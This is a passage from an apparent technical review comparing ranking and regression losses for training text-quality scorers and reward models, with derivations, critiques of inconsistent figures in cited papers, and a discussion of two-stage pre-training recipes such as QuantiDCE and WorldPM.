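The loss doesn't change with $c$, so its derivative with respect to $c$, which is the sum of the gradients for all the texts, is zero. Training therefore raises some scores for a prompt and lowers others by the same total amount, and the loss provides no signal about their average.

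Doubling the scores changes most of the losses. Bai and colleagues describe ranking losses as unaffected by any change that preserves rank, which is true of NDCG but not of the losses. When the scores double, the RankNet loss falls because the lead widens, while the ListNet loss rises because a lead of 2 is further from the correct 0.5 than a lead of 1.

The constant can also differ between prompts, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes for the Bradley-Terry loss. For example, two responses to one prompt might deserve 0.9 and 0.8, and two responses to another might deserve 0.3 and 0.2. A scorer that gives the first pair 2 and 1 has the same ranking loss whether it gives the second pair 5 and 4 or −5 and −6. If it gives them 5 and 4, it rates the worst of the four responses above the best. A filter that applies one cut-off to all prompts could then keep the bad responses and reject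 the good ones.

The number of additive constants that a ranking loss leaves free depends on which texts are compared. In *QuRating*, the judge compared web documents that weren't responses to a prompt, and it could compare any two. These comparisons link the whole collection, so only one constant is free. DialogRPT was trained on pairs of Reddit replies to the same comment, so each comment has its own free constant. A single encoder scores the replies to every comment and will probably give similar comments similar constants, but the loss doesn't ensure this.

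Bai and colleagues trained small neural networks to rank search results labeled relevant or irrelevant, and measured how inaccurate the resulting values were as probabilities. On one dataset, training with a pointwise loss gave a log loss of 0.60, while training with a listwise loss gave 23.8. (Log loss measures the error of predicted probabilities, and answering 50% every time gives 0.69.) The listwise loss also gave a slightly lower NDCG, at 0.458 compared with 0.463.

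A ranking reward in reinforcement learning also ignores how far apart the scores should be. In *Remedy-R*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade translations from 0 to 100 and rewarded it for ordering pairs correctly. They note that grades of 100 and 99 earn the full reward even when the human ratings are 100 and 0, and they also reward closeness to the human ratings.

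### How much regression narrows scores

Regression, by contrast, fits the level of the ratings, but its predictions are less spread out than the ratings unless it is perfectly accurate.

Let $f$ be the prediction and $y$ the rating. A linear output layer can multiply all predictions by a number and add a constant. If training has found the best multiplier and constant, no further change to either lowers the squared error, so both derivatives are zero:

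$$E[y-f]=0,\qquad E[(y-f)\,f]=0$$

Together these mean that the error $y-f$ is uncorrelated with the prediction, so the covariance of $y$ and $f$ equals the variance of $f$. The correlation is then

$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,f)}{\sigma_y\,\sigma_f}=\frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_y\,\sigma_f}=\frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_y}$$

The right-hand side is the separation ratio, the standard deviation of the predicted scores divided by that of the true scores. For a well-fitted regression, this ratio equals the correlation between predicted and true scores, so a scorer with a correlation of 0.75 should have predictions three quarters as spread out as the true scores. The equality is exact on the data used for fitting and approximate on new data of the same kind.

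This narrowing is a sensible response to uncertainty. If a text is equally likely to deserve 0.4 or 0.8, predicting 0.6 minimizes the expected squared error. But uncertainty doesn't justify extreme compression. A scorer with a correlation of 0.5 and a separation ratio of 0.1 could lower its error just by multiplying its deviations from the average by five.

Regression also learns order. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that lowering the squared error lowers an upper bound on the number of misordered pairs. A simple version of the argument starts from the fact that a scorer can misorder two texts only if its error on their difference is at least as large as their true gap $g$. The average squared error on a difference is at most four times the mean squared error on single texts, so

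$$P(\text{wrong order})\le\frac{4\,\mathrm{MSE}}{g^2}$$

With a mean squared error of 0.01, at most 16% of pairs with a gap of 0.5 can be in the wrong order. For pairs with a gap of 0.1, the bound exceeds 100%, so it doesn't rule anything out. Ordering every pair correctly does not limit a scorer's squared error.

### Five losses on the same explanations

Bailleux and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether ranking losses avoid compression. In their April 2026 paper, they trained scorers on the five-level sets of explanations described earlier, using squared error, a Bradley-Terry loss, RankNet, ApproxNDCG and ListNet. The abstract also lists LambdaRank, but the comparison of losses has no results for it. Each scorer is an encoder with a two-layer head and an unbounded output. Training ran for up to 50 epochs and ended early if results stopped improving.

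They then used the scorers as reward models to train GPT-2 medium, a language model with 355 million parameters, to write explanations. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Loss | NDCG of five texts | Spearman | Separation ratio | PPO steps to converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.789 | 0.512 | 0.089 | never |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.815 | 0.547 | 0.124 | 3,200 |
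| RankNet | 0.856 | 0.682 | 0.341 | 1,800 |
| ApproxNDCG | 0.874 | 0.721 | 0.523 | 1,400 |
| ListNet | 0.996 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 1,000 |

The guitarist example shows what the separation ratios mean. The scorer trained with ListNet gave the five explanations 0.91, 0.71, 0.52, 0.32 and 0.13. The one trained with squared error gave them 0.51, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, so the nonsense about penguins scored almost as well as the human explanation. After PPO with the ListNet reward, explanations averaged 4.1 out of 5 for quality and 9% contained errors. The figures were 3.2 and 18% with Bradley-Terry, and 2.9 and 34% with squared error. ListNet also did best on all four datasets that Bailleux and colleagues tried.

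They conclude that regression squeezes scores into a range too narrow for PPO to learn from, and that ranking losses prevent this. The reported numbers have too many problems to support this as a general claim, which would mean that no one should train a reward model by regression.

### Problems with the reported numbers

The table above is supposed to show results for RoBERTa-base, but its rows for squared error, RankNet and ApproxNDCG match the DeBERTa-v3-base rows in an appendix table to three decimal places on every measure the two tables share. Two different encoders would hardly ever match this closely on even one row, so at least one set of rows is probably mislabeled.

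The ListNet results for RoBERTa are also inconsistent. In the main comparison, NDCG is 0.996, Spearman correlation 0.920 and the separation ratio 0.920, but in the appendix's comparison of encoders the same combination has 0.891, 0.751 and 0.765. The fairest comparison is probably the one for DeBERTa, where ListNet still comes first, but by a smaller margin, with 0.912, 0.798 and 0.847.

Bailleux and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.481 for the true scores, which is hard to reconcile with the way they built the data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest possible standard deviation is 0.5, which requires half the texts to score 0 and the other half 1. The published ranges of the five levels imply about 0.27. Dividing the reported spreads by 0.27 gives separation ratios of about 0.16 for squared error, 0.6 for RankNet, 0.9 for ApproxNDCG and 1.5 for ListNet. By that calculation, ListNet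 exaggerates the differences between texts by about half, and ApproxNDCG comes closest to the true spread.

The NDCG values have a similar problem. For five texts, one from each level and scored at the midpoint of its level's range, a random ordering has an average NDCG of about 0.85, or 0.83 with exponential gains. The regression scorer's NDCG of 0.789 would be worse than that, although its Spearman correlation of 0.512 is far better than chance. Both figures can be right only if the NDCG was computed from different labels, such as levels numbered from 0 to 4.

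Bailleux and colleagues also can't have used the ListNet formula they printed. For five texts with ratings between 0 and 1, that formula never gives a loss below about 1.49, even when the scores are perfect, but they report a training loss of 0.132. Their code may sharpen the ratings before turning them into shares. That would make the scores that minimize the loss more spread out than the ratings, which could by itself raise the separation ratio.

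Bradley-Terry and RankNet use the same formula for each pair, yet their separation ratios are 0.124 and 0.341, probably because RankNet was trained on more pairs. Bailleux and colleagues report that computation grows in proportion to the number of texts for Bradley-Terry and to the square of that number for RankNet, which suggests that RankNet used all ten pairs in a set and Bradley-Terry only some.

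RankNet's low separation ratio is also odd because a fully trained RankNet scorer should spread the texts far more widely than the ratings do, which would put the ratio well above 1. A fair explanation is rated above a good one about one time in seven, so RankNet's loss is lowest when the good one scores $\log 6$, or 1.8, higher. Their ratings differ by only 0.175 on average.

### Whether regression causes the compression

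The argument against regression depends on the result for squared error. A scorer that recognised the level of every explanation and predicted that level's average would have a correlation of 0.93 with the true scores. The remaining variation is random, so no scorer could do much better. The derivation above gives this scorer a separation ratio of 0.93 too. Even a mediocre regression with a correlation of about 0.5, close to the reported Spearman figure, should have a ratio of about 0.5.

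The reported 0.089 is less than a fifth of that. If the correlation was 0.512, the scorer's squared error was about 92% of the variance of the ratings. Multiplying the scores' deviations from their average by 5.8 would have reduced this to 74%, and changing the weights and constant in the head's last layer would have been enough to do it. Either training missed this easy improvement or the figures are wrong, and squared error itself would not cause either problem.

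Bailleux and colleagues illustrate compression with labels of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 that become predictions of 0.52, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48. Minimising squared error can't produce this result, because the predictions average 0.5 and the labels average 2, so adding 1.5 to every prediction would reduce the error. A mismatch between the scales of the labels and the outputs is a more natural explanation.

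ListNet's formula makes such a large difference between the two losses even less plausible. When the ratings lie between 0 and 1 and the scores are close to them, the amount by which ListNet's loss exceeds its minimum is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i(e_i-\bar e)^2,\qquad e_i=s_i-y_i$$

where $\bar e$ is the average error on the prompt's $n$ texts. This is half the squared error after subtracting the average error for the prompt. For ratings of 1, 0.5 and 0 and three equal scores, the exact excess is 0.078 and the approximation gives 0.083. On such labels, ListNet is close to a regression that ignores each prompt's overall level. It should narrow scores about as much as ordinary regression does, and a tenfold difference in the separation ratio needs some other cause.

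These doubts also apply to the PPO runs, which have further problems. PPO supposedly ran for 3,000 steps, yet Bradley-Terry "converged" at 3,200. The reward also included a penalty of 0.1 times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model had drifted from the original language model. The regression scorer's outputs covered a range of 0.094, so a KL divergence of 0.94 was enough to cancel the entire difference between the best and the worst explanation. ListNet's outputs covered a range of 0.889, so cancelling the difference took a KL divergence of 8.9. Relative to the range of scores, the penalty was therefore about nine times as strong for the regression reward. A run with the regression scores multiplied by ten would show whether their narrow range or their poor order caused the failure.

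The paper shows that a badly compressed reward can stall PPO under a fixed penalty, but it doesn't show that regression produces such rewards.

### Other comparisons of ranking and regression

In *ReMedy*, Tan and Monz (2025) found that training on preferences worked better than regression for scoring machine translations. Human ratings of translations are noisy, with Kendall correlations between raters of about 0.2 to 0.45, and they argue that a scorer can learn which of two translations is better more reliably than it can learn the ratings themselves. They trained XLM-R-large, an encoder with about 500 million parameters, with a Bradley-Terry loss and compared it with COMET-22, a regression scorer built on the same encoder. Their scorer identified the better of two translation systems in 85.8% of cases, compared with 82.8% for COMET-22. On individual translations, the figures were 55.4%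 and 54.5%.

COMET-22 and ReMedy also differ in more than their losses. COMET-22 computes its score from separate vectors for the source, the translation and the reference, while ReMedy uses one summary vector. ReMedy's loss has extra terms, including a penalty on scores above 3 or below −3.

Without that penalty, a version of ReMedy based on a two-billion-parameter decoder produced scores with a mean of 17.2 and a standard deviation of 5.4. Its accuracy was 79.6% on systems and 52.2% on individual translations, worse than COMET-22, which has a quarter as many parameters. With the penalty, the mean fell to 1.3 and the standard deviation to 0.5, and accuracy rose to 90.9% and 54.9%. The loss is shift-invariant, so raising all the scores equally does not reduce it, contrary to Tan and Monz's explanation for the high scores. Only widening the better translation's lead over the worse one reduces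 the loss, and the average is free to drift. Their result is what the mathematics predicts, and the opposite of the compression that Bailleux and colleagues report for the same loss.

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, found a large advantage for regression. They trained each of 40 language models, with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, using both regression and Bradley-Terry losses on HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings and pairwise comparisons of responses. Regression did better for 37 of the 40 models, and average accuracy on *RewardBench* was about 76% for regression and 63% for Bradley-Terry.

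Many of the Bradley-Terry runs look like training failures. Fourteen scored below 60%, where guessing gives 50%, and a ten-billion-parameter model scored only 57.7%. Bradley-Terry training lasted one epoch, or roughly 106 updates, and the first 20 were a warm-up at reduced learning rates. Regression training lasted two epochs. The regression models also predicted five separate qualities, and Ahrabian and colleagues chose the weights for combining them by testing on human preferences. Their conclusion that Bradley-Terry training is less stable and depends more on a strong base model is safer to rely on than the 13-point difference.

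An earlier study, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), used the same data with more careful tuning and a much larger model, of 70 billion parameters. Regression on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%, and the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss scored 91.5%. Annotators had also marked each preference as slight, clear or strong. Multiplying the loss for each pair by this strength, from 1 to 3, raised Bradley-Terry to 92.7%, while using the strength as a margin inside the formula left it at 91.5%. Starting from the regression model and continuing with the strength-weighted loss gave 93.7%. When both losses train properly on good data, the choice between them seems to change the result by about a percentage point.

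Work on search engines is more favourable to ranking losses. *Scaling Laws for Cross-Encoder Reranking* (Seetharaman, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) trained encoders of 17 million to one billion parameters to pick out relevant passages, using one relevant and ten irrelevant passages per query. At one billion parameters, RankNet had the highest NDCG, 0.378, with ListNet about 2 points lower and a pointwise loss 4 to 5 points lower. However, the gaps between the scores of relevant and irrelevant passages were erratic under RankNet. A measure that depends on those gaps got worse between 150 and 400 million parameters, although the ranking didn't.

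This result may not carry over to text quality, because relevant and irrelevant passages are much easier to tell apart than good and fair essays. The pointwise loss also used only yes-or-no labels, while a quality regression uses graded ratings.

### Choosing a loss

For clean levels, ListNet is the natural ranking loss if the spacing between ratings is meaningful, because its optimum reproduces that spacing. If the developer knows only that gold beats good and good beats fair, the spacing is arbitrary, and ListNet will reproduce it anyway. Margin ranking makes fewer assumptions in that case, and unlike RankNet, it stops pushing scores apart once they are correctly ordered by the chosen margin. Ye and colleagues designed a multi-level ranking loss for this kind of data.

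RankNet suits noisy pairs because the score gap that minimizes its loss reflects how often judges disagree. Doubtful pairs end up close together and clear ones far apart, whereas margin ranking treats them alike. RankNet needs some limit on the size of the scores, such as ReMedy's penalty. Labels for how strongly annotators prefer one text are worth using when available. Bailleux and colleagues also recommend pairwise losses for noisy annotations, but ListNet beats RankNet on all four of their datasets, so the case for RankNet depends on how its optimal gap reflects disagreement and on the search results.

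Comparing the pairs in a long list adds little computation. A list of 100 texts has 4,950 pairs, but comparing two scores takes a handful of operations, while an encoder needs tens of billions to read one text, whichever loss is used. Memory is the tighter limit, since all the texts in a list must usually fit into one update. Fainzilber and Plavner found little difference between losses on their lists of up to 20 texts. ListNet reached an NDCG of 0.961 on the top three places and LambdaLoss 0.958, and ListNet's lead was somewhat clearer in Spearman correlation, at 0.779 to 0.754. Freezing the first six layers of the encoder lowered NDCG by 1.6 points, several times the effect of changing the loss. LambdaRank and LambdaLoss make most sense when only the top few places matter.

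A developer who has usable ratings should also train a regression scorer. If its scores look compressed, comparing the separation ratio with the correlation on the training data shows whether the training went wrong. If the two are about equal, the scorer needs better data or a better encoder. If the ratio is far lower, the problem is in the training, and the first things to check are the learning rate, the label scale and whether training stopped too early.

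## Pre-training on order, then fitting to a few human ratings

A ranking loss can train an encoder on unrated texts, but it doesn't set the level of the scores. Human ratings can set that level, but they are slow to collect. Yuan, Wang and colleagues report in *Better Correlation and Robustness* that rating 600 conversations with five annotators each took about 100 hours and produced about 500 usable examples. At that rate, a training set of 13,118 conversations would take more than 2,600 hours. The two-stage recipe needs far fewer ratings because it trains the scorer on a large collection of ordered texts first, then fits it to a few hundred ratings.

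In 2021, Ye and colleagues gave the first clear description of the recipe for scoring text. Their model, QuantiDCE, scores the coherence of a reply, meaning how well it fits the conversation so far.

### Stage one: the multi-level ranking loss

QuantiDCE is a BERT encoder with a three-layer head that ends in a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first training stage uses the DailyDialog++ sets, with random replies at level 1, adversarial replies at level 2 and reference replies at level 3.

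Let $s_{jk}$ be the score of reply $k$ at level $j$, and let $e_j$ be the average score at that level. With $L$ levels, the loss for one context is the sum of three terms:

$$\text{separation}=\sum_{j<l}\max\bigl(0,\;(l-j)\lambda-|e_l-e_j|\bigr)$$

$$\text{compactness}=\sum_{j,k}\max\bigl(0,\;|s_{jk}-e_j|-\mu\bigr)$$

$$\text{ordering}=\sum_{j<l}\max\bigl(0,\;e_j-e_l\bigr)$$

The separation loss is zero when the average scores of neighbouring levels differ by at least $\lambda$, those of levels two steps apart by at least $2\lambda$, and so on. The compactness loss is zero when every reply scores within $\mu$ of its level's average. The ordering loss is zero when better levels have higher averages. Ye and colleagues set $\lambda=0.3$ and $\mu=0.1$.

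Here is an example with two replies per level instead of five:

| Level | Scores | Average | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, reference | 0.70, 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2, adversarial | 0.25, 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 + 0.05 |
| 1, random | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 |

Levels 1 and 2 are 0.25 apart, which is 0.05 short of the margin. Levels 2 and 3 are 0.40 apart, and levels 1 and 3 are 0.65 apart against a required 0.6, so neither pair adds to the loss. The averages are in the right order. The total loss is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.15.

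Suppose the scorer instead reverses the scale, giving the random replies 0.70 and 0.90 and the reference replies 0.10 and 0.20. Separation and compactness stay at 0.05 and 0.10 because both depend only on distances, so only the ordering term penalizes a reversed scale. It rises to 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.65 = 1.30, which brings the total to 1.45.

The gradients of the separation and ordering terms can cancel, a weakness that Ye and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose two levels are in the wrong order by $\delta$, which is less than their margin $m$. The separation term is then $m-\delta$ and the ordering term is $\delta$, so their sum is $m$ whatever $\delta$ is, and they provide no gradient for that pair. Training still works, presumably because contexts with the right order do provide a gradient and the same encoder scores them all. A single signed term, $\max(0,\,m-(e_l-e_j))$, would provide a gradient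 for the misordered pair too and make the ordering term unnecessary. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2022), in *SelF-Eval*, made this change for a scorer of whole conversations and report equal performance with less training time.

### Errors in the printed formulas

The formulas above correct the published ones in two places. Ye and colleagues define the centre of a level as the sum of its scores, but it should be the average. If five reference replies each score 0.8, their sum is 4.0, and the compactness term penalises each reply for being 3.2 away from that sum. Minimising that version would keep all scores below about 0.025, but the published plots show three well-separated levels.

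They also print the ordering term as $\max(0,\,e_l-e_j)$, where level $l$ is the better one, which penalises the correct order. They can't have trained with both that sign and their own numbering of the levels, because the finished scorer agrees with human ratings when the loss includes this term and disagrees when it doesn't. Ma and colleagues write the average correctly, but they also print their signed term the wrong way round, so conversations with more damage would score higher. Anyone who implements this loss from either paper should first test it on a small example like the one above.

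### How large a margin a bounded scale can hold

On a scale from 0 to 1, no two scores can be more than 1 apart. The separation term requires a distance of $(L-1)\lambda$ between the best and worst levels, so it can reach zero only if

$$(L-1)\lambda\le 1$$

With a margin of 0.3, three levels need 0.6 of the scale and four need 0.9. Five would need 1.2, which is impossible.

With a margin of 0.3, this failure leaves a constant in the loss and also trains the scorer to crowd the levels toward both ends of the scale. With five levels, the top and bottom fall short of their required distance by at least 0.2. Each of the three middle levels splits the scale into two parts that together need 1.2 but have only 1, which adds at least another 0.2. The separation term therefore never drops below 0.8. Evenly spaced levels at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give 1.0, while levels at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1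 reach the minimum of 0.8.

For five levels, the margin $\lambda$ must be less than 0.25, because a sigmoid approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them. In the five-level explanation sets of Bailleux and colleagues, the midpoints of the score ranges are only 0.15 to 0.20 apart, so a margin of 0.15 would suit both the scale and the labels. Their own scorers had unbounded outputs, so the scale did not limit the margin. The tolerance $\mu$ should shrink with the margin, because neighbouring levels can overlap once $2\mu$ exceeds $\lambda$.

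A ranking loss normally leaves a free constant for every prompt, but the bound limits how much that constant can vary. With three levels and a margin of 0.3, the separation loss can be zero only if the worst level averages at most 0.4 and the best at least 0.6 in every conversation. Scores from different conversations are therefore roughly comparable after stage one. Ma and colleagues use the whole scale, with a margin of 0.5 for three levels and expected averages of 0, 0.5 and 1. This removes the free constant but pushes raw scores ever further into the flat ends of the sigmoid, causing saturation.

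### Stage two: fitting the ratings without forgetting

For stage two, Ye and colleagues used 300 human ratings of replies in DailyDialog conversations, 270 for training and 30 for validation. A model with about 110 million parameters can easily memorise 270 ratings and lose what it learned in stage one in the process.

Their guard against this is a form of distillation. They make two copies of the stage-one model, freeze one as the teacher and train the other as the student. The loss for a text with rating $y$ and student score $s$ is

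$$(y-s)^2+5\left(\sum_{t=0}^{13}\lVert O_t-\hat O_t\rVert^2+\sum_{t=1}^{12}\lVert A_t-\hat A_t\rVert^2\right)$$

$O_t$ and $\hat O_t$ are the outputs of layer $t$ in the teacher and the student. Layer 0 holds the vectors that represent the input tokens, layers 1 to 12 are BERT's layers, and layer 13 is the prediction layer. $A_t$ and $\hat A_t$ are the corresponding attention matrices, which record how much each token draws on every other token. The teacher and student start out identical, so the second part is zero at first. It grows as the student becomes less like the teacher, so the student can fit a rating only where doing so changes the network little.

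The formula comes from TinyBERT, a method for making BERT smaller. The word "distillation" can mislead here because the teacher and student have the same size and layers, so the finished scorer is as slow as the original.

The restraint affects the values of the scores as well as their order. If the output of the prediction layer is the score itself, the loss includes $5(s_0-s)^2$, where $s_0$ is the stage-one score. Leaving out the other layers, the best compromise for a single text is

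$$s=\frac{y+5s_0}{6}$$

A text with a stage-one score of 0.9 and a human rating of 0.5 would end up at 0.83, one sixth of the way to the rating. The other layers limit this change further. Texts share one encoder, so some scores will move more than others, but a weight of 5 on the old scores and 1 on the human ratings clearly favours the old scores.

### How much each stage contributes

Ye and colleagues tested on replies from two other collections: ConvAI2, in which strangers chat in assigned roles, and EmpatheticDialogues, in which people talk about their feelings. Each figure is the average of the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations with human ratings.

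| Version | ConvAI2 | EmpatheticDialogues | Ratings used in stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.501 | 0.360 | 0.771 |
| Stage two with squared error only | 0.299 | 0.247 | 0.915 |
| The same, with the encoder frozen | 0.430 | 0.335 | 0.354 |
| No stage two | 0.484 | | |
| No stage one | 0.325 | | |
| No separation term | 0.364 | | |
| No compactness term | 0.489 | | |
| No ordering term | −0.462 | | |

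Most of the performance comes from stage one. A scorer trained without human ratings reached 0.484 on ConvAI2, ahead of GRADE, the best earlier scorer in the comparison, at 0.452. Skipping stage one lowered performance by 0.176. The true effect may be a little smaller, because the version without stage one may have kept the distillation term, in which case its teacher was a plain BERT with an untrained head.

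Training with squared error alone produced a model whose correlation with ratings was 0.915 on its training data but only 0.299 on ConvAI2, far below the model it started from. Freezing the encoder and training only the head did less harm, but Spearman correlation still fell from 0.540 to 0.477 because a three-layer head is flexible enough to reorder texts. An order-preserving adjustment of the finished scores would have kept it at 0.540.

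These tests don't separate forgetting from the effect of a change in subject matter, because the ratings came from DailyDialog, the test replies did not, and there is no result for unseen DailyDialog replies. Yuan and colleagues ran a small test on a single source, splitting FED, a set of 375 rated replies, into 70% for training and 30% for testing. BERT trained directly on the ratings reached a Spearman correlation of 0.240, and BERT that first went through their pre-training reached 0.372. They describe no guard against forgetting in the second stage, and the scorer didn't collapse. With only about 110 test replies, though, each correlation is uncertain by nearly 0.2 either way. The guard may matter most when a developer fits a scorer to one kind of text and uses it on another.

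Removing the ordering term turned the correlation negative (−0.462), as expected from the worked example, because nothing then determines which end of the scale is good. The table describes versions with one component missing, so this version presumably went through stage two as well. If so, training on 270 human ratings failed to correct the reversed scale, which shows how strongly the distillation term constrains the student.

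Stage two added only 0.017 to the correlation on ConvAI2. With 600 test replies, sampling error alone can move a correlation of 0.55 by nearly 0.06. Comparing versions on the same replies is more precise than that, but Ye and colleagues report a single figure per version and no spread across training runs. As they added ratings in steps of 5%, the correlation first fell, which they attribute to noisy samples. It returned to its starting level at about 70% of the data, or roughly 190 ratings, and ended about 0.02 higher. A developer with only 100 ratings would therefore have had a better scorer without stage two.

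### Why stage two can matter more

This two-stage training was used on images before QuantiDCE, and the second stage helped much more there than in QuantiDCE. In *RankIQA*, Liu, van de Weijer and Bagdanov (2017) blurred, compressed and otherwise damaged photographs by known amounts. They trained a network with margin ranking to put less damaged images first, then fitted it to human ratings with squared error. On TID2013, a benchmark with 24 types of damage, the overall Spearman correlation was 0.612 for training on the ratings alone, 0.623 for ranking alone and 0.780 for both.

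The results for single types of damage explain the jump. Stage one compared images only within a type, so nothing in the loss determined whether a heavily blurred photograph should score above a slightly noisy one. The network ordered images well within most types, but its scores were not comparable across types. Fitting to human ratings, which covered all the types, made them comparable. It also worsened the order within types, with the correlation falling in 18 of the 24. For the first type in the benchmark, it dropped from 0.891 to 0.667. It would be useful to know whether a guard against forgetting, which Liu and colleagues did not use, could have kept both gains.

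Stage two had less of this kind of error to correct in QuantiDCE, because the margins on a bounded scale had already aligned scores across conversations. A developer can therefore expect stage two to help more when the ordered sets come from separate groups that stage one never compares, such as essays and summaries, and the ratings cover all of those groups.

### The choice of pre-training loss

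Ye and colleagues also compared six losses for stage one, each followed by the same stage two:

| Stage-one loss | Levels | ConvAI2 | EmpatheticDialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 2 | 0.457 | 0.317 |
| Margin ranking | 2 | 0.457 | 0.353 |
| Supervised contrastive | 3 | 0.462 | 0.289 |
| Fast-approximated triplet | 3 | 0.469 | 0.328 |
| Margin ranking between all levels | 3 | 0.479 | 0.352 |
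| Multi-level ranking | 3 | 0.501 | 0.360 |

The two-level losses treat both random and adversarial replies as bad. Binary cross-entropy trains the scorer to classify replies as good or bad. The contrastive and triplet losses pull together the vectors of replies at the same level and push apart those at different levels. Neither of these accounts for the order of the levels, and the contrastive loss produced distinct groups of scores in the wrong order.

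The multi-level ranking loss came first on both collections, but the comparison is weak evidence that three levels are better than two. On EmpatheticDialogues, margin ranking with two levels was only 0.007 behind, and it matched or beat every other three-level loss. A small benefit is unsurprising, since the order of the two lower levels is only an assumption. Two-level margin ranking would be a reasonable default for a developer who doesn't trust the middle level.

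### Which epoch counts as the best

In their comparison of stage-two losses, Ye and colleagues label the results for ConvAI2 and EmpatheticDialogues "best epoch" and those for the training ratings "last epoch". They don't explain how they chose the best epoch. The README for their released code mentions a results file that collects correlations with human judgments during training. If those correlations came from the test collections, and they picked the epoch with the highest correlation out of 20, the results are too favourable, and selection alone could explain a gain of 0.017.

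The reported figure of 0.299 for the version trained with squared error alone is evidence against epochs having been picked by test results. An epoch of stage two is only 27 small updates, so after the first epoch even this version should still have been close to its starting value of 0.484, and picking by test results would have found that early model. The epochs may instead have been chosen using the 30 validation ratings. That would be proper procedure, but 30 ratings are far too few, because a correlation of 0.5 measured on 30 texts is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.73.

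The results also depend partly on chance in how the 300 ratings are split. In the README, the authors say that they forgot to set a random seed when they generated the stage-two data, and they ask users to use their files to reproduce the results. Yuan and colleagues avoided both problems in their main experiments by always using the last epoch and averaging four training runs. With so few ratings, repeating stage two on several random splits is also sensible.

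### Whether the scores match human ratings

Ye and colleagues say that QuantiDCE can "reflect the actual human rating standards", but they report only correlations, which can't show whether the scores have the right values. They had ratings for 900 test replies, so they could also have reported the average error or compared average scores with average ratings. Liu and colleagues similarly claim that the second stage "effectively calibrates" their network, and they too report only correlations.

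The other evidence is mixed. Stage two raised the Pearson correlation on ConvAI2 by 0.023 and the Spearman correlation by 0.014. The slightly larger gain in Pearson would fit with the scores becoming more linearly related to the ratings, though the difference is tiny. In the score plots, scores for the top and bottom levels spread out after stage two and began to overlap with those for the middle level, which is closer to how people rate.

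Ye and colleagues also print two replies with their scores on a scale from 1 to 5. Human raters gave the replies 2.10 and 2.50, QuantiDCE gave them 2.85 and 3.94, and GRADE gave them 4.52 and 4.27. QuantiDCE was closer to the human ratings than GRADE both times, but its error of 1.44 on the second reply is large for a five-point scale. It also scored both replies higher than the raters did, though two hand-picked examples can't establish a bias.

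The design of stage one gives another reason for doubt. If the three levels settle at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the compactness term confines their replies to 0.1–0.3, 0.4–0.6 and 0.7–0.9, so no training text should score 0.35. Yuan and colleagues observe that the loss produces a score distribution with three peaks. Average human ratings don't have these gaps, so stage two has to fill them in using few ratings, while the scores are pulled strongly towards their old values.

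They also found that scorers trained on constructed good and bad replies do poorly on texts of medium quality. Their baseline, a BERT model with a triplet loss, had a Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.073 among the middle half of texts and 0.125 among the rest. Part of that gap is unavoidable because texts in the middle are closer in quality. The 0.125 is also odd, because the correlation on all texts was 0.261, and leaving out the middle should normally raise it.

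Their remedy is more convincing than their diagnosis. They replaced 20% of the training examples with two kinds of medium-quality examples. One kind uses an earlier line of the conversation as the reply, which keeps the topic without answering anything. The other keeps the true reply and the line before it but scrambles the earlier conversation. The correlation rose to 0.131 in the middle and 0.163 at the ends, with the larger gain in the middle. For a scorer on a fixed scale, adding a few mediocre texts in stage one may help more than refining the loss further.

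### Later versions of the recipe

Some successors dropped the human ratings. Ma and colleagues replaced some, all or none of the turns in a conversation with random ones and treated the share of intact turns as its quality. Their scorer was trained only on these levels, and its scores look too extreme. In two printed examples, it gave 0.84 and 0.09 where people gave 0.77 and 0.25. Bailleux and colleagues also left out the second stage.

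Ma and colleagues also retested QuantiDCE on the FED replies. Its Spearman correlation with overall quality was 0.014, compared with 0.292 for their own scorer. Overall quality includes more than coherence, and Ma and colleagues had no reason to tune a rival method carefully. But QuantiDCE's correlation with relevance, which is close to what it should measure, was only 0.085. It had reached 0.554 on ConvAI2 but was nearly useless on FED, even after being fitted to 300 ratings from a third source.

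*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used the same two stages on a far larger scale. It pre-trained language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the StackExchange forums, ordered by votes, and then fine-tuned them on human or AI preferences. In a trial comparing forums, with 800,000 pairs from each, accuracy on *RewardBench* was 84.4% for StackExchange, 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora.

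The benefit of pre-training was largest where preference data were scarce. Averaging the 18 benchmark results that Wang and colleagues report for each model gives these gains in accuracy:

| Preference pairs in stage two | Gain, 7 billion parameters | Gain, 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 2.6 points | 3.3 points |
| 100,000 | 1.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 800,000 | 1.3 points | 0.3 points |

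This is better evidence for the recipe than QuantiDCE's because it includes more tests and three sizes of second stage. It only partly applies to small scorers. Before fine-tuning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any test with objectively correct answers, and tests of subjective preference showed no steady benefit from more pre-training at any size. Wang and colleagues suspect differing preferences, since the larger runs came to favour shorter answers than some judges do. A few ratings from the intended readers would be the natural way to correct such a mismatch.

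The second stage of *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) uses 150,000 prompts, each with three responses that annotators ranked from best to worst. Like the second stage described above, it teaches the model only order and doesn't put scores on a fixed scale, so a developer who needs scores between 0 and 1 still has to collect ratings.

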